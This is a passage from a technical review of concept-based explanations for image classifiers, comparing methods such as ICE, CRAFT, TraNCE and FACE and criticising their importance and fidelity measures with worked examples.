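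Hossain and colleagues compared the graph head with the original network and with two simpler heads, a linear one and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small stack of dense layers. The ImageNet classes are again ambulances and recreational vehicles, and the other three data sets contain skin lesions. The table gives the ResNet-50 results as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one.

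| Data set | Original network | Graph head | MLP head | Linear head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.980 | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| HAM10000 | 0.891 | 0.923 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| PH2 | 0.903 | 0.960 | 0.897 | 0.887 |
| Derm7pt | 0.828 | 0.868 | 0.810 | 0.810 |

Hossain and colleagues summarise this as an average relative improvement of 3.7% over ResNet-50. The results with the other two encoders are evidence against a general advantage. With DenseNet-201, the graph head beat the original network on two data sets and lost on two. With MobileNet-V2, it lost on all four, with the largest gap on Derm7pt, where it scored 0.830 and the original network scored 0.901. Across the three encoders, the graph head won six comparisons and lost six. The largest gain in the table is on PH2, which has only 200 images, so its test set contains about 30.

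The simpler heads did worse than the original ResNet-50 on every data set, so the gain depends on the graph network, the part of the new head that is hardest to follow. A person can read a linear head's weights directly, but the graph head needs a separate importance measure. Hossain and colleagues use the size of the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to each node. This measure has no sign, so unlike Pw, it can't distinguish a concept that supports the class from one that counts against it.

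The measure picks out nodes that matter. When Hossain and colleagues set nodes to zero in order of importance, performance fell faster than when they did so in random order, and average performance over the whole sequence was 10 to 16 points lower. The threshold shortens some explanations considerably. An average of two out of ten concepts remained active on PH2, compared with 6.4 out of eight on the two ImageNet classes.

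### Activations that do not add up

ICE, CRAFT and G-CBM assume that weighted sums of fixed directions describe activations well. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraNCE* that the relationships among channels are too complex for this assumption to hold, especially in tasks with very similar classes, such as breeds of dog.

TraNCE replaces NMF with a variational autoencoder. One network compresses the activations at each position into a few scores, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the activations from them. The scores are drawn at random around values that the first network computes, and training also keeps their distribution close to a standard bell curve. For ResNet-50 with 32 concepts, the first network reduces 2,048 numbers to 1,024, then 512, then 32, and the decoder reverses the sequence. The classifier's head can process the decoder's output, so TraNCE is invertible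 in the same approximate sense as ICE.

Akpudo and colleagues tested four ImageNet classes on two networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3. TraNCE's agreement with the original class scores was 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points higher than that of ICE with NMF. It was higher than CRAFT's in five of the eight comparisons and lower in three, with no difference above half a point. Ordinary PCA did best for eagles on ResNet-50, with 98.7% against 98.2% for TraNCE. Akpudo and colleagues propose a second measure, coherence, for the consistency of the predictions, but ICE, CRAFT and TraNCE all score above 99% on it.

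Their conclusion that a valid decomposition should be non-linear is stronger than the results support. The autoencoder has about five million weights per class, while 32 NMF directions contain about 65,000 numbers. If the activations at this layer were strongly non-linear, the autoencoder's extra flexibility should have let it beat CRAFT more clearly.

TraNCE also does not preserve the linear identity. Suppose a decoder rebuilds one channel as max(0, s₁ − s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of two concepts. Raising s₁ from 1 to 2 raises the channel by 1 if s₂ is 0, but has no effect if s₂ is 3. The first concept therefore has no fixed direction, so its weight can change from image to image even when the head is linear. Akpudo and colleagues still describe the concepts with a single fixed matrix, but a decoder with non-linear layers does not reduce to such a matrix.

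The method also has practical drawbacks. Akpudo and colleagues acknowledge that it needs extra computation and is sensitive to its settings, and they are unsure whether it suits transformers. Of 32 concepts, only 15 to 24 differed clearly from the rest, depending on the class and the network. The others were duplicates or hard to interpret.

MCD offers a good defence of treating concept contributions as linear at the last layer. A linear head can separate only linear structures, so a curved arrangement of activations has only a linear effect on the prediction. This defence does not extend to earlier layers, where non-linear steps follow.

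It is also unclear whether the sum of two concepts' activations corresponds to a picture containing both. Neukirch and colleagues mixed ConvNeXt's activations for two images and generated pictures from the result. The pictures matched the mixed activations worst when the two images had roughly equal weight, which suggested to them that such an average is not well defined in general. Yet the generator often combined the foreground of one image sensibly with the background of the other. Adding activations may therefore work better for an animal and its surroundings than for two parts of the same animal, the case where ICE most needs it to work.

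## Measuring how much each concept matters

The factorisation finds patterns that account for the activations, but the head may not use all of them. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. A grass concept may be necessary to reconstruct the activations even if the network hardly uses it to recognise the dog. Someone who sees grass in the crops could easily assume that the network relies on it, so importance needs its own measure. Bhusal and colleagues try to avoid the problem by making the factorisation agree with the model's predictions.

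### TCAV scores

The oldest measure in this literature comes from TCAV. For an image x and a concept direction v of length 1, it uses the directional derivative

D(x) = ∇h(g(x)) · v

where ∇h is the gradient of the class logit with respect to the activations. D(x) is the rate at which the logit rises for a small step in the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which D(x) is positive. The direction can come from labelled examples, as in the original method, or from a row of P.

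The score doesn't measure the size of the effect. Suppose D is 0.01 on each of three zebra photographs for one concept, and 10, 10 and −0.1 for another. The first concept scores 1 and the second only 0.67, although the second has far more influence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use the magnitude instead. A concept that has no effect on the head's output has D = 0 everywhere and scores 0, the same as a concept that always counts against the class. With a linear head, D is the same for every image, so the score can only be 0 or 1.

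Counting signs also makes the score unstable. If D is 0.01 in one run and −0.01 in the next, the image's contribution changes from 1 to 0. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that more example images may not help. They make the concept direction more precise, but if the concept has almost no effect, the contribution can still be about equally likely to be 1 or 0. The paper replaces this contribution with Φ(αD), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls its steepness. With α = 10, D values of 0.01 and −0.01 give 0.54 and 0.46, while a value of 0.5 still gives practically 1.

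In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues object to the derivative itself. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, and they expect the noise to grow with the number of layers between the chosen layer and the output. The average weights that ICE uses at earlier layers are also derivatives. Zhang and colleagues estimate each one with a small step forwards and backwards along the concept direction p:

(h(a + εp) − h(a − εp)) / 2ε

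ICE uses the same derivative as TCAV but keeps its size instead of counting signs, although *A Holistic Approach* lists ICE among the methods that use TCAV's measure. Averaging over many positions reduces the noise.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) gives other reasons for caution at early layers. It shows that concept vectors found at different layers can have inconsistent effects and that the vectors of different concepts can be entangled. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating importance afterwards by designing a network in which one can trace a concept's contribution to the logit from any layer, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

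### Weights and contributions

With a linear head there is nothing to estimate. The weight of concept i is its entry v_i in the list Pw, and its contribution to the logit is

c_i = s_i v_i

where s_i is its mean score in the image. In the previous section's example, the contributions are 1 × 2 = 2 for grass and 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 for fur.

The weight alone is a poor guide to importance, partly because it depends on the arbitrary scale of the direction, but this scale cancels out in the contribution. Giving every direction the same length would also remove the dependence on scale, but the weight would still not reflect how much of the concept is in the picture. A concept with a weight of 5 and a score of 0.1 adds only 0.5 to the logit, while one with a weight of 1 and a score of 3 adds 3.

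### Sobol indices

CRAFT uses a measure from sensitivity analysis that also works when the head is not linear. It multiplies each concept score by its own random number M_i between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuilds the activations from the masked scores, and passes them through the head to get an output Y. It does this many times with new masks. The total Sobol index of concept i is

T_i = E[V(Y | M_~i)] / V(Y)

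where V is the variance, E is the average and M_~i stands for the masks of all the other concepts. To compute the numerator, one fixes those other masks, measures how much Y varies when only M_i changes, and averages this over many settings of the other masks. The denominator is the variance of Y when all the masks change. In practice, one can run the head on pairs of masks that differ only in concept i and take half the mean squared difference between the two outputs. This needs no gradients.

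With a linear head, the index has a simple formula. The output is

Y = b + Σ_j M_j c_j

A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. With the other masks fixed, the variance of Y is therefore c_i²/12, whatever values they have. Because the masks are independent, their variances add up, so V(Y) = Σ_j c_j²/12. The twelfths cancel:

T_i = c_i² / Σ_j c_j²

For contributions of 2 and −0.5, the indices are 4/4.25 = 0.94 and 0.25/4.25 = 0.06.

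At the last layer, the index follows from the contributions but conveys less, because squaring removes their sign. Fur would have an index of 0.06 whether it added 0.5 to the logit or subtracted 0.5, so a user can't tell from the index whether fur is evidence for the class or against it. Squaring also exaggerates differences, since grass contributes four times as much as fur but has an index sixteen times as large.

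Sobol indices are more useful at earlier layers, where concepts can interact. Suppose a head responds only when two concepts occur together, so that Y = M₁M₂. Each concept then accounts for 3/7 of the variance by itself, and the remaining 1/7 comes from their interaction. Each concept's total index includes the whole interaction, so it equals 4/7, or about 0.57. Total indices can therefore add up to more than 1, so they aren't shares of the prediction.

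### Deleting and inserting concepts

Concept deletion tests a ranking of concepts by setting their scores to zero one at a time, from the most important to the least, and recording the logit after each step. A good ranking makes the logit fall quickly, so a lower average logit is better. Concept insertion starts with every score at zero and restores the scores in the same order, so a higher average logit is better.

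In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues used both tests to compare Sobol indices with TCAV scores. They ran the experiment on a ResNet50V2 with 100,000 random ImageNet images, and repeated it with five random seeds. Ranking the concepts by Sobol index gave steeper curves in both tests than ranking them by TCAV score. The same was true when they extracted the concepts with PCA and two other factorisations instead of NMF.

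This is good evidence that TCAV scores rank concepts badly, but weaker evidence that Sobol indices rank them well. Deletion sets concept scores to zero, and the masks used to compute Sobol indices shrink them towards zero, so the test resembles the Sobol method. TCAV is also a weak baseline because it doesn't measure the size of a concept's effect.

A small example shows what Sobol indices get wrong. If a linear head has no constant term and three concepts contribute 3, −2 and 1, the logit is 2.

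| Order of deletion | Start | After one | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Sobol index: 3, −2, 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| By contribution: 3, 1, −2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −0.25 |

The Sobol ranking deletes the −2 second because its square is large. That raises the logit when the aim is to lower it.

### The best ranking at the last layer

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues treat the concept scores as the network's input. Methods that assign importance to pixels can then assign it to concepts, and with a linear head each method reduces to a short formula.

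| Method | What it measures for concept i | Result with a linear head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | The gradient times the score | c_i |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient on the way from zero to the actual scores, times the score | c_i |
| Occlusion | The drop in output when the score becomes zero | c_i |
| RISE | The average output under random masks that leave concept i intact | c_i/2 plus a constant |
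| Gradient, SmoothGrad | The gradient at one point, or its average over noisy copies | v_i |
| VarGrad | The variance of the gradient over noisy copies | 0 |

The published derivation for integrated gradients mistakenly includes an extra factor of one half. This doesn't affect the ranking of the concepts, but their contributions would no longer add up to the logit.

Fel and colleagues prove that the first four methods are optimal for deletion and insertion at the penultimate layer. Their proof uses matroids, a tool from combinatorics, but the basic reason is that deleting a concept subtracts its contribution from the logit. Deleting concepts in order of contribution, largest first, therefore gives the lowest possible logit at every step. The four methods are also optimal on a third test, μFidelity, which deletes random groups of concepts and correlates the change in output with the sum of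 their importance scores. Each method's score increases linearly with the contribution, so the correlation is exactly 1.

The result holds only if the head is linear and deletion means setting a concept's score to zero. It also concerns predictions from the reconstruction, so it doesn't cover the residual. It is nearly true by definition, because the deletion test equates importance with the effect of removing a concept, which in a linear head is the concept's contribution. It is still useful in practice because it shows that, at the last layer, no more elaborate measure can beat the product of score and weight on these tests.

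The guarantee does not hold at earlier layers. Suppose a head computes max(s₁, s₂) + s₃, with concept scores of 3, 3 and 1. Deleting only the first or only the second concept leaves the output at 4, because the maximum is still 3. Occlusion therefore ranks the third concept first, and deleting concepts in that order gives outputs of 4, 3, 3 and 0, with an average of 2.5. Deleting the first two concepts before the third gives 4, 4, 1 and 0, with a better (lower) average of 2.25. When Fel and colleagues tested eight methods on four blocks of ResNet-50, the average results improved towards the end of the network.

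Contributions also show how importance varies within a class. Fel and colleagues find the most important concept in each image, then report how often each concept ranks first (its prevalence) and how often the network classifies those images correctly (its reliability). For "lemon", the texture of the peel ranked first in 90% of the images. When a pile of round, yellow objects ranked first, the network was right only 40% of the time, a weakness that a single importance score for the class would not have revealed.

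### Why a beagle and not a foxhound

Someone looking at a misclassified picture usually wants to know why the network preferred one class to another. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore explain the margin, the logit of one class minus the logit of the other. They apply integrated gradients to the margin, from a baseline where every concept score is zero. With a linear head, each concept's importance is its contribution to the first class minus its contribution to the second.

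If a concept for drooping ears adds 3 to the score for "beagle" and 2.8 to the score for "English foxhound", it matters a great deal to both classes but adds only 0.2 to the margin between them. A concept that adds 0.5 to "beagle" and subtracts 0.5 from "English foxhound" adds 1 to the margin. Visser and colleagues don't use Sobol indices because they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers a score.

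Researchers extracted ten concepts per class from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 that often confuses beagles with foxhounds. One of the ten beagle concepts strongly favoured the foxhound. Another was important for beagles in general but mattered much less to the choice between the two breeds. Several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects on that choice partly cancelled out. The model confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and in that comparison more of the concepts raised the beagle logit without raising the ridgeback logit much.

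To test the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. The contrastive ranking also did better than ranking by ordinary importance for the first class, most clearly for concepts that favoured the second class. An ordinary ranking isn't designed to find those concepts, so the comparison somewhat favoured the contrastive ranking.

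The test is more informative than it might seem, because it doesn't use the reconstruction. If a is the original activation and p is a concept direction of length 1, removing one concept gives

a − (a · p)p

The optimality theorem doesn't cover this kind of removal, so it didn't guarantee a good result. Visser and colleagues warn that NMF loses too much information for users to rely on the exact size of the scores, but they found that the order and signs of the scores were still informative.

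They also checked whether the top two concepts were specific to the pair. For 12 classes, they compared the change in the pair's margin with the change in a broader margin, such as dogs against everything else:

specificity = pair change / (pair change + group change)

For beagles and foxhounds, removing the concepts also removed much of the general evidence for a dog, so specificity was low. Specificity tended to rise as the second class became less similar to the first. Much of this pattern may occur whichever dog concepts are removed, because removing dog-like evidence lowers the beagle and foxhound logits together but hardly affects the logit of an unrelated class. The margin between distant classes therefore changes more.

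### Concepts that separate two classes

Concepts fitted to beagles alone may not include what distinguishes them from foxhounds. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, build the comparison into the factorisation instead. To explain why a network prefers class A to class B, they proceed as follows:

1. Take images that the network assigns to each class and keep the positions whose activations most support the prediction.
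2. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of A from those of B.
3. Multiply the activations at each position in the images of A by the classifier's output, or by zero if the position falls on B's side.
4. Factorise the result into six concepts with NMF.

Positions that are typical of A but not of B now dominate the table. Herdt and Otero Baguer assume that all six concepts matter and don't score them afterwards.

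Herdt and Otero Baguer tried this on Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies, using a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes to its input. Explaining each breed separately gave almost identical concepts, such as noses, eyes and ears. The contrastive concepts for the malamute included grass, paws on grass and what looked like the tops of human heads. To check the human-head concept, they pasted a person into the corner of 60 images that the network had classified as huskies.

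| Change to the image | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| Person added | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Black patch of the same shape added | 0.342 | 0.189 |

The black patch shows that covering part of the picture doesn't explain the rise for "malamute". But the person was cut from a photograph that the network had classified as a malamute, so the cut-out may have contained other evidence for that breed. A person from an unrelated photograph would have been a better control.

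A larger experiment tested the direction of the linear classifier. Herdt and Otero Baguer moved the activations of images of class B towards class A by ten different distances and reported the best one. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the average probability of A rose from almost zero to 0.335, and A became the top class for 34% of the pairs. On the adversarially trained network, the figures were 0.637 and 79%. The experiment didn't test the six concepts, and choosing the best of ten distances inflated the results. The pairs were also random, so few can have been as similar as the two sled dogs.

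In a separate test, Herdt and Otero Baguer combined the best image crop for each of a class's six concepts into one picture. For these single-class explanations, they weighted the activations with an attribution method instead of the linear classifier. With concepts from the last convolutional layer, the ordinary ResNet-50 recognised the intended class for 94.1% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The rate was 71.0% when the crops came only from images that the network had assigned to other classes. For example, it classified a combination of crops from images it had labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball as a basketball. With concepts from an earlier layer, the rates were 56.3% and 30.0%.

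The malamute failed this test when explained alone. Given its six crops, the network assigned "malamute" a probability of only 0.14, behind "Eskimo dog" at 0.37. With the crops from the contrastive explanation, the probability of "malamute" rose to 0.50. Like ACE's collages, such pictures don't show that the network relied on the concepts when classifying a particular photograph.

Evidence for one class is not always evidence against another. Herdt and Otero Baguer also contrasted two similar-looking skin tumours, basal cell carcinoma and trichoblastoma, in a model that segments tissue images. Masking the 20% of pixels most typical of trichoblastoma raised the average peak prediction for carcinoma from 0.013 to 0.408. Masking the carcinoma evidence in carcinoma images lowered the predictions for both tumours.

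### Activations that no image produces

Sobol masks, deletion and integrated gradients all run the classifier head on activations that didn't come from a real photograph. A mask might remove the concept for a dog's head while leaving the one for its eyes at full strength. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common ways of editing a network's activations and found that each moved them away from their natural distribution. It distinguishes harmless changes, which later layers ignore, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that natural inputs don't use. Its experiments don't involve NMF, but the distinction applies to it.

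A linear head applies the same weights to any activation, so deleting the grass in the running example removes exactly 2 from the logit, whether or not the remaining activations look natural. With ReLUs in the head, the effect of a deletion can depend on the remaining activations. Suppose a unit computes max(0, body − 2 × head), and the dog's head score in real photographs is always at least half the body score, so the unit is always zero. If a mask sets the head score to zero in an image with a body score of 2, the unit outputs 2, and the dog's head appears to have an influence through a unit that never responds to a real photograph.

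NMF gives some protection against unnatural activations, because deleting a concept can't make the reconstruction negative. Removing grass from the mean activations (2, 1.5, 1) leaves (0, 0.5, 1). Visser and colleagues' projection would subtract 1.1 times the grass direction and leave (−0.2, 0.4, 1), which a ReLU could not output. Negative values do no harm at the last layer, where they used the projection, but could at an earlier one. Even a non-negative result may be far from the activations of any natural image. The out-of-distribution scores in *A Holistic Approach* don't show whether this happens, because they describe complete reconstructions, not masked ones.

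Zero may also be the wrong baseline. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), on language models, notes that setting activations to zero typically takes a network outside its normal range, and favours replacing them with values from other inputs. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) adds that a direction that is always large can act as a constant, so zeroing it does great damage even if it carries no information about the input. Replacing it with its average avoids this damage.

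The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of concepts. Suppose the class's average scores are 0.9 for grass and 0.1 for fur. The image in the running example has scores of 1 and 0.5, so it differs from the averages by 0.1 and 0.4. If the masks shrink the scores towards these averages instead of zero, the contributions become 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for grass and 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 for fur. The Sobol indices change from 0.94 to 0.2 for grass and from 0.06 to 0.8 for fur.

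Both answers are correct, but they measure different things. The zero baseline shows what the grass adds to the logit compared with having no grass. The average baseline shows why this picture's logit differs from a typical class member's. CRAFT's formula allows other baselines, but Fel and colleagues use zero.

Deleting a concept score holds all the others fixed, so it measures only how the head uses the concept. Whatever the baseline, it doesn't show what would happen if the grass were missing from the photograph itself. The encoder would then process a different picture, and other concept scores could change too. Hesse and colleagues found that pasting patches into an image lowered channels that responded to other parts of it, so removing an object could raise some channels.

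## Fidelity to the model's predictions

With a linear head, concept contributions add up to the logit of the reconstruction, not the original logit. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* that the explanation's error about the original logit equals the difference between the two logits. Fidelity measures how small such differences are.

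### Labels and scores

Zhang and colleagues define two measures of fidelity. The first is the share of images for which the original model and the concept version choose the same class. The second is the relative error of a class score,

relative error = Σ|z − ẑ| / Σ|z|

where z is the original logit, ẑ is the logit from the reconstruction, and the sums run over images. If three photographs have original logits of 10, 8 and 2 and the concept version gives 9, 8.5 and 1, the relative error is 2.5/20 = 12.5%.

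The two measures can disagree. If a beagle scores 10 and every other class scores below 2, the concept version can be wrong by several units without changing the label. If the beagle scores 5 and the foxhound 4.9, an error of 0.2 may change it. The relative error also depends on where zero is. Adding 10 to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on differences, but would reduce the error in the example from 12.5% to 5%. Relative errors are therefore hard to compare across networks.

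Fidelity, which is easily confused with accuracy, is agreement with the original model's predictions. The ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues explained classifies about 76 of 100 ImageNet photographs correctly, and a perfectly faithful concept version would make the same mistakes on the other 24. A version that classified all 100 correctly would agree with the original on only 76, so it would explain the original poorly despite being more accurate.

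High fidelity also doesn't show that the model uses the concepts to make its predictions. Treating each of the 2,048 channels as a concept would give perfect fidelity without explaining the predictions. The two factorisations in the three-position example gave identical predictions but attributed those predictions to different concepts. Low fidelity is more informative because it shows that the concepts leave out something the head uses.

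### ICE's experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and k-means on ResNet-50, using their fits with 5 to 50 concepts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 species of birds. They measured fidelity on images that the factorisation had not used.

PCA had the highest fidelity on both measures. NMF was close behind, though the gap widened as the number of concepts grew, and k-means was clearly worst. The methods ranked in the same order on reconstruction error. Zhang and colleagues attribute NMF's disadvantage partly to its constraints, since it can't use negative numbers and has no separate average to start from. They also note that PCA keeps its existing directions when it adds a new one, while NMF has to refit all of them.

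With 30 or more concepts, PCA and NMF both lost the 2–5% in accuracy mentioned earlier. The restriction to five candidate classes also applies to label agreement. The test would not have detected a reconstruction that made a class outside those five the most likely, so it doesn't establish how often the two versions agree when all 1,000 classes are candidates. The relative error is similarly limited, because Zhang and colleagues computed it only for the true class. A reconstruction could preserve the beagle's logit exactly and still raise the foxhound's above it.

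### From reconstruction error to prediction error

With the class weights (1, 0, −0.5) from the earlier example, an error of 0.1 in the second channel does not change the logit, while the same error in the first channel changes it by 0.1.

Softmax can magnify this. Suppose two classes are tied and the network multiplies its logits by 50 before the softmax. An extra 0.1 for one class then becomes an advantage of 5, and that class's probability rises from 50% to 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 99.3%. Bhusal and colleagues use a similar argument to conclude that a low reconstruction error does not control how much the predictions change.

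That conclusion is too strong. The weights and the multiplier are fixed once the network is trained, so a small enough error always has a small effect. In the tied example, an error of 0.001 would move the probability only to 51.2%. Kůr and colleagues extend the limit given earlier for a linear head to other heads:

prediction error ≤ L × reconstruction error

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the head, the largest factor by which the head can enlarge a change in its input. For a single logit computed from pooled activations, L is the length of that class's weight vector, as before. The errors are root mean squares over images, and the prediction is the logits before the softmax.

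Kůr and colleagues also measured how far the error in the logits falls below the rule's limit. For each of three random seeds, they took 25,000 ImageNet images, fitted five methods to half of them and tested on the other half. With 25 NMF concepts, the error was 26% of the limit for pooled activations and 10% for the last grid. One reason is that the reconstruction errors lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the head's output. On the grid, errors at different positions also partly cancel when the head averages them.

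The 26% hardly depends on the method or the number of concepts. It was between 25% and 27% for PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder, each with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. On this network, then, the logit error is nearly proportional to the reconstruction error, so a method that reconstructs the activations better should also preserve the logits better. This is good evidence that reconstruction error is a useful guide on average, but even a small error can change the prediction for a photograph whose top two classes are nearly tied.

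Some of the lost accuracy might come from using the original head, which was trained on real activations. To check this, Kůr and colleagues trained new heads to predict the original logits from the concept scores. For NMF, the new heads reduced the error by at most about 6%. So most of the missing information is not in the scores, and a better head can't recover it.

### FACE

Bhusal and colleagues respond to the problem by making the factorisation itself depend on the predictions. Their method, FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction), dates from October 2025 and adds a second term to the NMF objective:

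minimise ½‖A − SP‖² + λ KL(p‖q), with S ≥ 0 and P ≥ 0

Here p is the list of class probabilities computed from the original activations, q is the list computed from the reconstruction, and λ sets the weight of the new term. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c ln(p_c / q_c)

The divergence is zero if the two lists are identical. In the tied example, p is (0.5, 0.5) and q is (0.993, 0.007), so it is 1.81.

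A result known as Pinsker's inequality connects this number to the change in the probabilities:

Σ_c |p_c − q_c| ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q))

In the tied example, the left side is 0.99 and the right side is 1.90. The left side can never exceed 2, so the bound barely restricts it. The bound is useful only when the divergence is small. On ImageNet, FACE's average divergence with a ResNet-34 was 0.220, which gives a bound of 0.66 and allows up to a third of the probability to move to other classes.

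The inequality that Bhusal and colleagues present as a guarantee of faithfulness holds for every method, including CRAFT, whose divergence of 0.240 gives a bound of 0.69. The user can calculate the bound only after the fit, by measuring the divergence, and could then just as well measure the change in the probabilities directly.

FACE otherwise follows CRAFT, including its crops and Sobol indices, and extracts 25 concepts. It needs a different solver because multiplicative updates don't work with the new term. The solver starts from a guess based on a singular value decomposition. It then repeatedly moves S and P a small step in the direction that reduces the loss and sets any negative entries to zero, until the loss changes by less than 0.001. For 1,500 images, this took about 26 seconds on an older graphics card. Bhusal and colleagues prove that plain gradient steps of a suitable size never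 increase the loss, but their software uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so the proof doesn't directly cover it.

### FACE against ICE and CRAFT

The evaluation used ten ImageNet classes, five classes from COCO (everyday scenes) and four attributes from CelebA (celebrity portraits). The attributes were black hair, blond hair, grey hair and wearing a hat. Each cell gives the result for ResNet-34, then MobileNetV2, and lower values are better.

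| Data set | Method | KL divergence | Mean squared error of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.359 / 0.469 | 0.296 / 0.117 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.240 / 0.400 | 0.451 / 0.191 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.220 / 0.221 | 0.497 / 0.180 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.596 / 0.631 | 0.308 / 0.111 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.600 / 0.793 | 0.457 / 0.192 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.458 / 0.296 | 0.462 / 0.166 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.212 / 0.121 | 0.148 / 0.135 |
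| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.110 / 0.160 | 0.498 / 0.247 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.021 / 0.022 | 0.375 / 0.156 |

FACE has the lowest divergence in all six comparisons. Its margin over CRAFT is small for ImageNet on ResNet-34 and large in almost all the others. ICE always has the lowest reconstruction error but never the lowest divergence, which seems to contradict the near-proportionality between the two that Kůr and colleagues found. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because ICE normally factorises single positions, while FACE and CRAFT factorise pooled crops.

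Reconstruction can also change the predicted label. Bhusal and colleagues used only images that the original model had classified correctly, so any error had to come from the reconstruction. For the COCO class "train", CRAFT's reconstruction kept only 40% of ResNet-34's correct predictions, while FACE's kept all of them. For "English springer", all three methods kept the label, but ICE and CRAFT changed the probabilities considerably. Because the study excluded misclassified images, it didn't measure fidelity to the model's mistakes, yet users most need an explanation for photographs like that of the astronaut.

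FACE also had the best scores for concept deletion and insertion in every comparison. These versions of the tests track accuracy instead of the logit, and higher scores are better for both. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the deletion scores were 0.891 for FACE, 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE. The scores rose steeply as the number of concepts increased to about 25, then levelled off.

FACE also concentrates importance in fewer concepts, which Bhusal and colleagues count as a further advantage. They measure this with the Gini index, which for 25 concepts ranges from 0, if all matter equally, to 0.96, if one has all the importance. In three of the six settings, FACE scored between 0.947 and 0.949, which is possible only if the top concept has at least 84% of the total. Sobol indices exaggerate such differences by squaring, but an explanation like this is still close to saying that a train is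 recognised by its "train" concept. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* warns about this problem with deletion tests, where the steepest possible drop comes from putting the whole object into one concept, which gives the user no more information than an ordinary heatmap.

### Does the extra term do the work?

Bhusal and colleagues varied λ on 10,000 ImageNet images with ResNet-34.

| λ | Average KL divergence | Average change in probabilities, Σ\|p − q\| |
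|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ | 0.302 | 0.532 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.302 | 0.532 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 | 0.532 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.713 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.781 |
| 10⁵ | 1.744 | 1.545 |

A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is far too small to affect the fit, so the first row is in effect ordinary NMF with FACE's solver. Raising the weight to 10⁻⁵ leaves the results unchanged to three decimal places, and raising it further makes the divergence worse. Yet Bhusal and colleagues say a small penalty, such as 10⁻⁵, significantly improves faithfulness, and they used that value to test different numbers of concepts on ImageNet and COCO.

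The increase is strange because, if the solver found the true minimum each time, giving the divergence more weight could never increase it on the data used for the fit. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching the probabilities of so many classes at once is difficult. That may be right, but it means that the solver fails to minimise the objective.

The starting guess had a much larger effect. For the class "golf ball" ("Golf" in the paper), a random start gave a divergence of 1.49 and a deletion score of 0.39, while a start based on a singular value decomposition gave 0.09 and 0.92. In the table of results, FACE has a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of the six settings, although its additional term can't reduce the lowest achievable reconstruction error. If both methods factorised the same activations, CRAFT's solver must have stopped at a worse solution in those four settings.

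Other results suggest that the KL term's weight is not negligible, since changing the term changed the divergence. When Bhusal and colleagues replaced it with one that matched the logits, the divergence on ImageNet rose from 0.220 to 0.315, and when they reversed the roles of p and q, it rose to 0.279. But both alternatives did worse than CRAFT, which has no such term and scored 0.240. The 0.220 is also hard to reconcile with the values of 0.302 or more in the table above, which come from the same network and the same number of images and concepts.

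The evidence for the new term is strongest on CelebA, where the results kept improving up to a λ of about 10⁵ and the divergence fell to a fifth of CRAFT's or less. A fair test on ImageNet would run FACE's solver from the same starting point with λ set to zero.

The gap is smaller in later results. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, by Bhusal and colleagues, compared the methods on far more classes, with 25 concepts each. The figures are the share of labels that the reconstruction preserved.

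| Classes and network | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ImageNet classes, ResNet-34 | 99.7% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| 364 types of scene, ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 94.7% | 99.4% |

ICE has no term for predictions, yet it nearly matches FACE, which has one. On MobileNetV3, a small network, CRAFT preserved only 83.9% of the labels and FACE 85.6%, so FACE's extra term did not prevent the failure there. Language-anchored concepts, whose scores are set in advance and held fixed during fitting, preserved 99.9% on the same network without any term for predictions.

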